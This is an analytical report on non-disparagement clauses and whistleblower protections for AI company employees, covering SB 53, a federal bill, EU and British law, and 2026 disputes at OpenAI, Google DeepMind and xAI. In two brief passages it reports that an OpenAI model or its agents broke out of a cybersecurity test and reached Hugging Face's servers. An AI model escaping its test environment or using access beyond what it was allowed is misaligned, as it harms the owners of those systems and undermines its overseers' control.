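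Few people read the hidden clause, and half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page that contained it. At first the noncompetes had no detectable effect on who accepted work from the competitor. After the first company sent a message reminding people of their obligations after leaving, noncompetes reduced moves to the competitor by 36% among people who had been shown the clause prominently and by 52% among those for whom it had been hidden. The noncompetes had an effect even in states where courts would not have enforced them.

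This resembles what happened at OpenAI, where people accepted a requirement to sign a release when they received their units and felt its effect only when a letter arrived at the end of their employment. In the experiment, removing the noncompete while keeping the NDA did not lead recruiters to share more confidential information, which also weakens the argument that a company needs the broader restriction to protect its secrets.

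Equity can discourage people from speaking even without a non-disparagement clause. In a 2016 study of American companies accused of misreporting their finances, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found that the companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the misreporting, and that those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. The companies may have had other reasons for granting the options, but employees whose savings depend on the share price have an obvious reason not to report something that would lower it.

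In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards seem to matter a great deal, which is a reason to take waivers of them seriously.

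### Other reasons to keep quiet

None of these studies followed people who had left AI companies. A Glassdoor review usually concerns pay or a bad manager, and the writer can stay anonymous. A former researcher who criticises an AI company's safety testing is easier to identify, because often only a few dozen people could know about it. The recruiters in the experiment risked an occasional freelance job, not several years' pay. Higher stakes should make people more cautious, but AI researchers can also afford better lawyers and find new jobs more easily than most workers. The studies make it very likely that OpenAI's clause had some effect, but they don't show how large it was.

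Many former employees would have stayed silent even without the clause. Some still had friends at the company or believed in its work. Others hoped to be hired by another AI company, where a manager might hesitate to take on someone who had publicly criticised their last employer. Anyone who still held units would have lost money if the criticism did the company real damage. Beth Barnes pointed out that ordinary confidentiality covered most of what they knew.

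OpenAI released most of its former staff from the ban in May 2024, but no flood of criticism followed. If the ban had been the main thing keeping them quiet, many more of them should have spoken. This suggests that these other reasons were important, but the test is imperfect because the company still controlled share sales and former staff still had a duty of confidentiality.

In the Glassdoor study, reviews became more critical after the new laws in the three states, even though the laws did not make anyone less loyal or less worried about their career and left trade secrets protected. The contracts themselves must therefore have been discouraging criticism.

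A non-disparagement clause can matter even if it silences only a few people. Suppose 500 former employees signed OpenAI's release and 480 of them would never have criticised the company anyway. The ban would affect only the other 20, but they might include the only people who had seen a serious problem and were willing to describe it. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Theranos depended on three former employees.

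## What rules and policies followed the OpenAI case?

Twelve days after OpenAI wrote to release most of its former staff from the ban on criticism, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for much broader protections. California has since passed a law protecting some AI workers who report dangers, the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI, and Congress has considered a federal law. None of these gives an American researcher a clear right to tell a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law.

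### The right to warn

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) describes them as prominent computer scientists.

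The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It would let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
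- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already met part of the first principle's requirements, but it had not promised to let its critics take part in share sales. Excluding them would hinder a vested benefit.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to stay free to go public until then. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected on X that this would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit, which could be dangerous. He also thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to talk about the meetings later.

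Achiam had a point, because the letter did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. An employee who disagreed with the board's answer could easily conclude that the process had failed. His objection is much weaker against the other three principles, which leave trade secrets protected.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the technology was crucial. It said employees could already use an anonymous hotline. No leading AI company is known to have adopted all four principles.

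### Letters from the Senate

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman a dozen questions about safety and the treatment of employees. They asked whether OpenAI would commit to not enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove other terms, such as exclusion from tender events, that it could use against people who raised concerns publicly.

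Jason Kwon answered at the end of the month. He largely repeated what OpenAI had told its former employees in May, including the exception for mutual agreements, and pointed to the hotline.

Senator Grassley also wrote to OpenAI in August, and a week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company for details of its whistleblower protections. None of these letters could force OpenAI to answer, since that takes a committee subpoena. But in October the company published its whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could then hold it to those terms.

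*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that publicity about the OpenAI case helped to interest Republicans in whistleblower laws, which people had sometimes seen as a Democratic, pro-labour cause. Grassley, a Republican, and Schatz, a Democrat, later sponsored the same bill.

### California's SB 53

California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the act's whistleblower protections to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

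The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 protects an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such incidents include model theft that leads to an injury and loss of control of a model that leads to a death. A member of a safety team would qualify, but an engineer who trains models or an assistant who sees an alarming email might not. The section does not mention contractors or former employees.

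A covered employee may report a violation of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
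- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a company releases a chatbot that its own tests show will sometimes give dangerous medical advice, the release is not on the list, no matter how many people it might harm.

The employee can report the problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate it. The Act forbids developers from making or enforcing any contract that prevents these reports. Other promises of silence remain binding, so a company could still try to enforce a non-disparagement clause against someone who gave the same information to a reporter.

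The law is stronger in its remedies than in whom it protects. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. She can also ask a judge for an emergency order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal, which helps an employee who cannot afford to wait years for a verdict.

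Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and must give those who do monthly updates on its response. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report. At Theranos, Tyler Shultz's email to Holmes about doctored research went to Balwani, who answered with threats.

Critics thought the legislature had conceded too much. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights but, as her title indicates, thought the protections fell short overall. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to a California State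 Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported the bill and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

"Illusion" is too harsh, partly because SB 53 added to an older law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected every employee in the state who reported a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 keeps that protection and creates new violations that employees can report. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, any of its California employees can report the violation, whatever their job.

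The public may hear little about such reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if it broke no law.

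The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the difference from SB 53 with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to foresee a catastrophe. Under the federal bill, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger could have been enough if OpenAI had failed to deal with it.

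The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager, but not those who go to the press. Employees could not waive the rights it creates, and companies could not require arbitration first. The waiver of whistleblowing claims in OpenAI's old General Release would therefore not have blocked a claim under this law.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could usually take the case to a federal jury if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

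These remedies suit fired employees better than people who have already resigned, who have no job to get back and no lost salary to double. OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's vested equity, which Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. The bill forbids discrimination in the conditions of "post-employment" and allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a court might apply it to a clawback or exclusion from a share sale. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation, so that the question isn't left to a judge.

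Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, suggest further amendments on behalf of two groups that campaign for stronger protection:

- **Silencing agreements.** The bill stops a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected report, but does not punish it for using an agreement that frightens people out of reporting. Gitau and colleagues want a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.
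- **The employer's response.** A whistleblower might have to prove that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. The company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defence.
- **Outside testers.** Developers often let independent organisations test a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. These testers may see that a company has hidden bad results, but the bill would not protect them from that company.
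- **State law.** A report that a company had broken SB 53 would not count as a report of a violation, because the bill covers only federal law.

The first amendment is probably the most important for former employees, because a rule that protects people after they report doesn't help those who are too afraid to report.

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* notes that the bill and its House companion were still pending more than a year later. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The two chambers were still reconciling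 their versions in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). At the start of December, the protections had not become law.

Broader AI legislation could help whistleblowers indirectly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three new federal proposals, one of which would require models to meet government safety standards. Releasing a model that failed them would then be illegal, and whistleblower law usually protects people who report illegal conduct.

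### Europe, New York and Illinois

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former employees, contractors and unsuccessful job applicants. It voids any agreement to waive its protections and requires member states to penalise retaliation. People are not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

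The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A person can go public if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. These protections resemble the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, but they partly address Achiam's objection because a court can check whether she met the conditions.

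The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. For the channel's first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act could not rely on the EU's whistleblower directive for protection if their employers identified them.

The EU whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU rules and acts that defeat their purpose, but not every danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a careless release that is lawful in California might be a breach in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can report it to the AI Office, but it is much less certain that she could use the directive against an American employer, because its protections work through member states' national laws.

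General employment law in New York and Illinois gives broader protection to people who report lawful dangers than SB 53, California's law for AI companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section like SB 53's. But the state's general labour law already protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. They can report to a supervisor or a public body. Illinois extended its general whistleblower law to such dangers in January 2025, before it passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the AI laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

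### What the companies promise

SB 53 sets a minimum for the largest developers, who must all give their safety staff an anonymous channel. Their own published commitments differ.

OpenAI's October 2024 policy provides a hotline for anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, whether inside the company or with the government. The same month, Anthropic made a narrower but unusual promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, any non-disparagement clause Anthropic offers will let people raise safety concerns publicly and reveal that the clause exists, exceptions that OpenAI's old agreement lacked.

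xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 has little more than a sentence on the subject. It states that employees have whistleblower protections that let them tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta have relied mainly on codes of conduct for the whole company, which forbid retaliation and offer hotlines. As listed companies, they must also have a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, but an employee worried about a model's abilities has no accounting complaint to make.

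Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure on companies to protect whistleblowers. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign.

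Google DeepMind's employees in London have legal protection that does not depend on company policy. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers, including former workers, who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It also protects disclosures to the press, but only if going public was reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must usually have told the employer or a regulator first, or have had good reason not to.

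### Trade secrets and security

Companies have a serious interest in limiting these rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out that legislators have to weigh useful disclosures against legitimate trade secrets. An employee can hardly prove that a test was inadequate without describing it, and that description may be valuable to a competitor. The federal bill would let her share it with any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they protect information.

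California dealt with this by requiring the attorney general to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing on a report. Congress could add a similar rule to the federal bill without reducing the number of people it protects.

The bill may give trade secrets more protection than its supporters intend. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not cover an employee who revealed a secret to report a danger that broke no law. Her company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and so unprotected. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but a nervous employee would have good reason to ask for clearer text.

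Security is a better reason to limit disclosures to the public than to limit reports to officials. If a researcher finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing her exchange with the model could teach others to make it. She could still tell a regulator everything, or tell a newspaper that the model had failed a safety test without explaining how. Hilton and colleagues accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

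Employers also worry about honest mistakes. A junior researcher may see an alarming result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" protects companies in that situation, which is a reason to keep it even though it burdens whistleblowers. But a mistaken report to a regulator does limited damage, and federal employees have been able to report substantial and specific dangers for decades without meeting any such condition.

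### One researcher and one newspaper

Suppose Anna, the imaginary researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, instead resigns from its San Francisco office in December 2026. She wants to tell a newspaper that OpenAI is about to release a model with a dangerous weakness. The company has followed its published framework and broken no law.

| Law | Former staff? | Contractors? | Dangers that break no law? | The press? |
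|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only catastrophic risks | No |
| Federal bill (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Under strict conditions |
| New York labour law | Yes | Individuals | Yes, for public health or safety | No |
| British law of 1998 | Yes | Many | Yes, for health or safety | Under strict conditions |

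Anna is better off than she was in 2024 because OpenAI has said it removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. She can tell the reporter that she considers the release reckless and use published information to explain why. But she owes this freedom mainly to the company's decision. If OpenAI brought the clause back, SB 53 would not prevent the clause from covering this interview.

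She runs into difficulty when the reporter asks for evidence, because the internal test results are confidential and OpenAI could sue her for disclosing them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her, and SB 331 does not help because OpenAI has done nothing unlawful.

She could take the results to the attorney general if she worked on safety and the weakness might cause a catastrophe. She would be wise to do so before her last day, because SB 53 protects "an employee" and the company might argue that she no longer was one. If the likely harm is smaller, the law gives her no comparable protection for reporting it to a California official.

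Her position would improve if OpenAI had skipped a test that its framework required. Skipping the test would violate SB 53, so she could report it to the state even if she had never worked on safety. She could also try to rely on SB 331 if she told the newspaper about it.

Gitau and colleagues propose changing the federal bill to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The amendment would protect Anna if she took her evidence to a regulator first and then to the newspaper if nothing happened. Under the bill as written, she would be better protected if she had worked for Google DeepMind in London.

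## Are AI company employees freer to speak since 2024?

In 2026, people leaving AI companies criticised them by name on social media and in newspapers, which hardly anyone leaving OpenAI had done before May 2024. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind staff in London discovered that their contracts forbade them for life from criticising Google, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information. It has become safer to criticise a former employer, but people who want to show evidence, or to keep their jobs, have gained much less.

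### Leaving and talking

In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week and publicized their departures, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes. Another of the four wrote an opinion piece for the New York Times.

The most widely read resignation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Paddo counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received in 2024.

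Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The speaker of New York's city council then invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

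Anthropic deserves credit because a serving manager could publicly agree with such an attack. But a company can easily tolerate criticism that its chief executive mostly shares. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. The company would find it harder to tolerate someone who accused it of hiding a failed safety test.

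The headline on Mills's article said Coxon "gave up his equity" to leave Anthropic. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four, so he would have lost his even if he had said nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected to lose units he had already earned because he refused to promise silence. Coxon's OpenAI equity is more relevant, because he still held some when he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Two years earlier, a former employee in that position would have had to worry about being left out of the next share sale.

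It is not publicly known whether Coxon had signed a non-disparagement agreement with either company. He must have left OpenAI in about the spring of 2026, well after it said it had removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic had promised that any such clause would let people raise safety concerns in public. If both companies kept to their policies, nothing he signed on leaving prohibited his posts. He was almost certainly still bound by ordinary confidentiality, but he could say that two companies were racing too fast without revealing confidential information.

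David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is better evidence that the company's policy change has lasted. He led the safety team's work on transparency, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing dangerous capabilities, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken", according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI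 safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. If he had resigned in early 2024, he would probably have received the same papers as Kokotajlo. Nobody has reported what he signed in 2026, if anything, but he was able to write a long critical essay under his own name.

爱范儿 quotes one sceptical reader who wanted to require anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Another summed up such resignations as "I have earned enough from AI, so now I can speak freely about it." This is unfair to Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic equity vested, but share sales may explain some of the new openness. OpenAI's staff have been able to sell far more of their equity than in 2024, and a company cannot threaten to withhold money that someone already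 has. Any openness that comes from share sales rather than better rules will not extend to junior staff who have sold nothing.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

OpenAI's retreat in 2024 did not change contracts at other companies. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. Like many of her colleagues, she was under a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes her dispute with Google over its military and government customers.

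Liguori objected mainly to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli state. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles on internal channels. She says that those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against "aggressive language". In April 2026, more than 600 employees, including her, petitioned Google's chief executive against a deal giving the Pentagon use of its AI, but Google signed it.

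She resigned on 20 October, published an open letter and began giving interviews. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". The distinction is sensible, because a fired employee loses future pay but can look for another job, while a lawsuit from a company worth about $3.5 trillion can take her savings as well.

Her colleagues then read their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (ETTE Media, 2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion of what the ban meant, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Many had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. They may well have forgotten it or never noticed it, like the recruiters in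 the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues.

In the first week of November, a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. Google says it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees, and it has changed the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The protesting employees want Google to remove the wording from existing contracts, which it has not done. Two of them described the dispute to the Washington Post, anonymously because they feared retaliation.

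In Google's defense, it has not sued Liguori, who broke the ban very publicly. It also has a legitimate interest in keeping current employees from attacking it in the press. But it does not need a lifelong clause for that, because employees already owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and by dropping the clause for new hires, Google has conceded that it can manage without one.

An executive's assurance is also weaker than an amended contract. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce its rights if somebody has relied on it, but in some cases they let the company revive those rights by giving reasonable notice. A former employee who gave an interview last month would probably be safe, but Google might still be able to warn her that the clause will apply to the next one. Some of OpenAI's emails to former staff in 2024 left the same uncertainty. Google could remove that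 uncertainty by sending each person bound by the clause a short letter permanently cancelling it.

One of the two employees who spoke to the Post said of the clause that even "if it's not enforceable", "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google has not explained why it wanted the clause, so its motive is open to dispute. The effect is easier to judge, because both employees disliked the contract but would discuss it only anonymously.

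### What British law makes void

British law already voids part of Google's clause. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added section 43J to the Employment Rights Act 1996. That section makes any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected whistleblowing disclosure. It covers both hiring contracts and exit settlements, and workers cannot waive it. Google therefore could not rely on the clause to sue a former employee over a protected disclosure.

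The words "in so far as" matter a great deal. The rest of the clause survives, so a former employee has to work out whether what she wants to say counts as a protected disclosure. It must meet several conditions:

- She must disclose information, meaning facts specific enough to show something. A bare opinion does not count.
- She must reasonably believe that the facts tend to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, or the concealment of one of these. It can happen in any country.
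- She must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest.

She needs to meet few conditions beyond this to tell her employer or the right regulator, but more to tell a newspaper. She must believe the allegations are substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She must normally also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have had good reason to expect punishment or the destruction of evidence if she did. This last requirement doesn't apply if the problem is exceptionally serious.

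Suppose a researcher leaves DeepMind with Google's clause still in her contract and gives an interview, unpaid. The outcome would depend on what she says:

| What she tells the newspaper | Could the clause still bind her? |
|---|---|
| A model gave testers dangerous help with a pathogen, and her manager ignored her report | Probably not |
| The same, but she had told nobody at Google or in government | Only if she cannot show a good reason for going straight to the press |
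| DeepMind's leaders are incompetent | Probably |
| Google should not sell AI to armies | Probably, unless she adds facts that point to a crime, a danger or a breach of law |

Liguori told ETTE Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company that the Nimbus contract could facilitate human rights violations. That is information, and British law can protect someone who draws attention to facts that are already public. She would still have had to show that it was reasonable to think those facts pointed to a crime or a legal breach, which Google would surely have contested. Her statement that she was "disgusted by Google" was an opinion, which the 1998 Act does not protect.

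A court case would be risky even for a former employee with a good argument. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so if she lost to Google, she could owe much of its costs as well as her own. Google would at least find it hard to silence her before trial, because under the Human Rights Act a judge should not ban publication at that stage unless the company is likely to show that publication should not be allowed.

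Employers in Britain take little risk by including such a clause, because the country has no general counterpart to the SEC's Rule 21F-17. If part of the clause is void, the employer loses only that part. Employees in London therefore had a legal right to disclose some dangers, but their contract gave them strong reason to think they did not.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI concerned confidentiality rather than a ban on criticism. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*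 (2026), a summary of the press coverage. The company did not say what the information was or who received it.

A week later the three published a letter denying the accusation. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before. They also urged OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

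Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a testing organisation. METR's head of research, Beth Barnes, had once signed the General Release. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

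OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted after a "thorough investigation" and that the researchers had violated clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts could both be true. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details, which implies that he did share something. OpenAI says the three went outside its procedures. An employee could carefully edit a document and still send it without the required approval. How serious that was depends on whether the material was dangerous or commercially valuable, whether managers knew about such exchanges and had tolerated them before, and whether OpenAI would have fired someone outside the safety team for the same thing. Nobody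 outside the company can answer these questions from what either side has published.

OpenAI has a good reason to control what its researchers share with outsiders. Details of how it monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and it could not work with outside testers if each researcher decided alone what to show them. It may also be unable to explain its decision fully without revealing the information it wants to protect.

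Even people who accepted this reasoning wanted to know more. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, had objected in 2024 to letting safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose confidential information. He repeated that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought that whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified depended largely on the type of information. OpenAI could meet this objection without publishing anything sensitive by letting an independent reviewer read the material and report whether it was as sensitive as the company claims.

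Until then, the dismissals will probably make other researchers cautious, whether or not OpenAI was right. Someone whose job includes answering METR's questions knows that a colleague with similar duties was fired over his contacts with METR, but doesn't know what the colleague did wrong. The safest course is to tell outside testers less than the rules allow. Theranos had a similar effect on its employees when it emailed the whole staff about a lawsuit against former employees.

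The law would probably not have protected the three if OpenAI's account is correct. METR is a private non-profit, so sending it a document does not count as a report under California's SB 53. They would have a better case if they had also raised a danger the law covers with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

In January, OpenAI had fired another critic, a senior executive who worked on safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that she lost her job within weeks of opposing a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that "almost no one can prove" that a firing like hers was retaliation. That overstates the difficulty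 in California, where the burden of proof can shift to the company. But that applies only if she made a protected report, and opposing a launch at a meeting may not count as one.

The three researchers could still defend themselves in public. They posted their letter on X a week after the first report, and Korbak repeated what OpenAI had told him about his dismissal. No published account mentions a threat to their equity. In April 2024, a departing employee who spoke publicly like this would have risked losing the equity she had already earned.

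### Going to court over Grok

A former engineer at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in California in 2026, claiming that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks connected with Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The complaint gives only his side, and xAI may have had other reasons for dismissing him.

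What he complained about could matter as much as the strength of his evidence. A warning that Grok's answers broke anti-discrimination rules might count as a report of unlawful conduct, which California protects whatever the employee's job. If he warned only that the chatbot was unsafe, he would have to name a law that it broke or meet the narrow terms of SB 53. The case could therefore show how much protection an ordinary engineer has when he complains internally about a product that is harmful but perhaps lawful.

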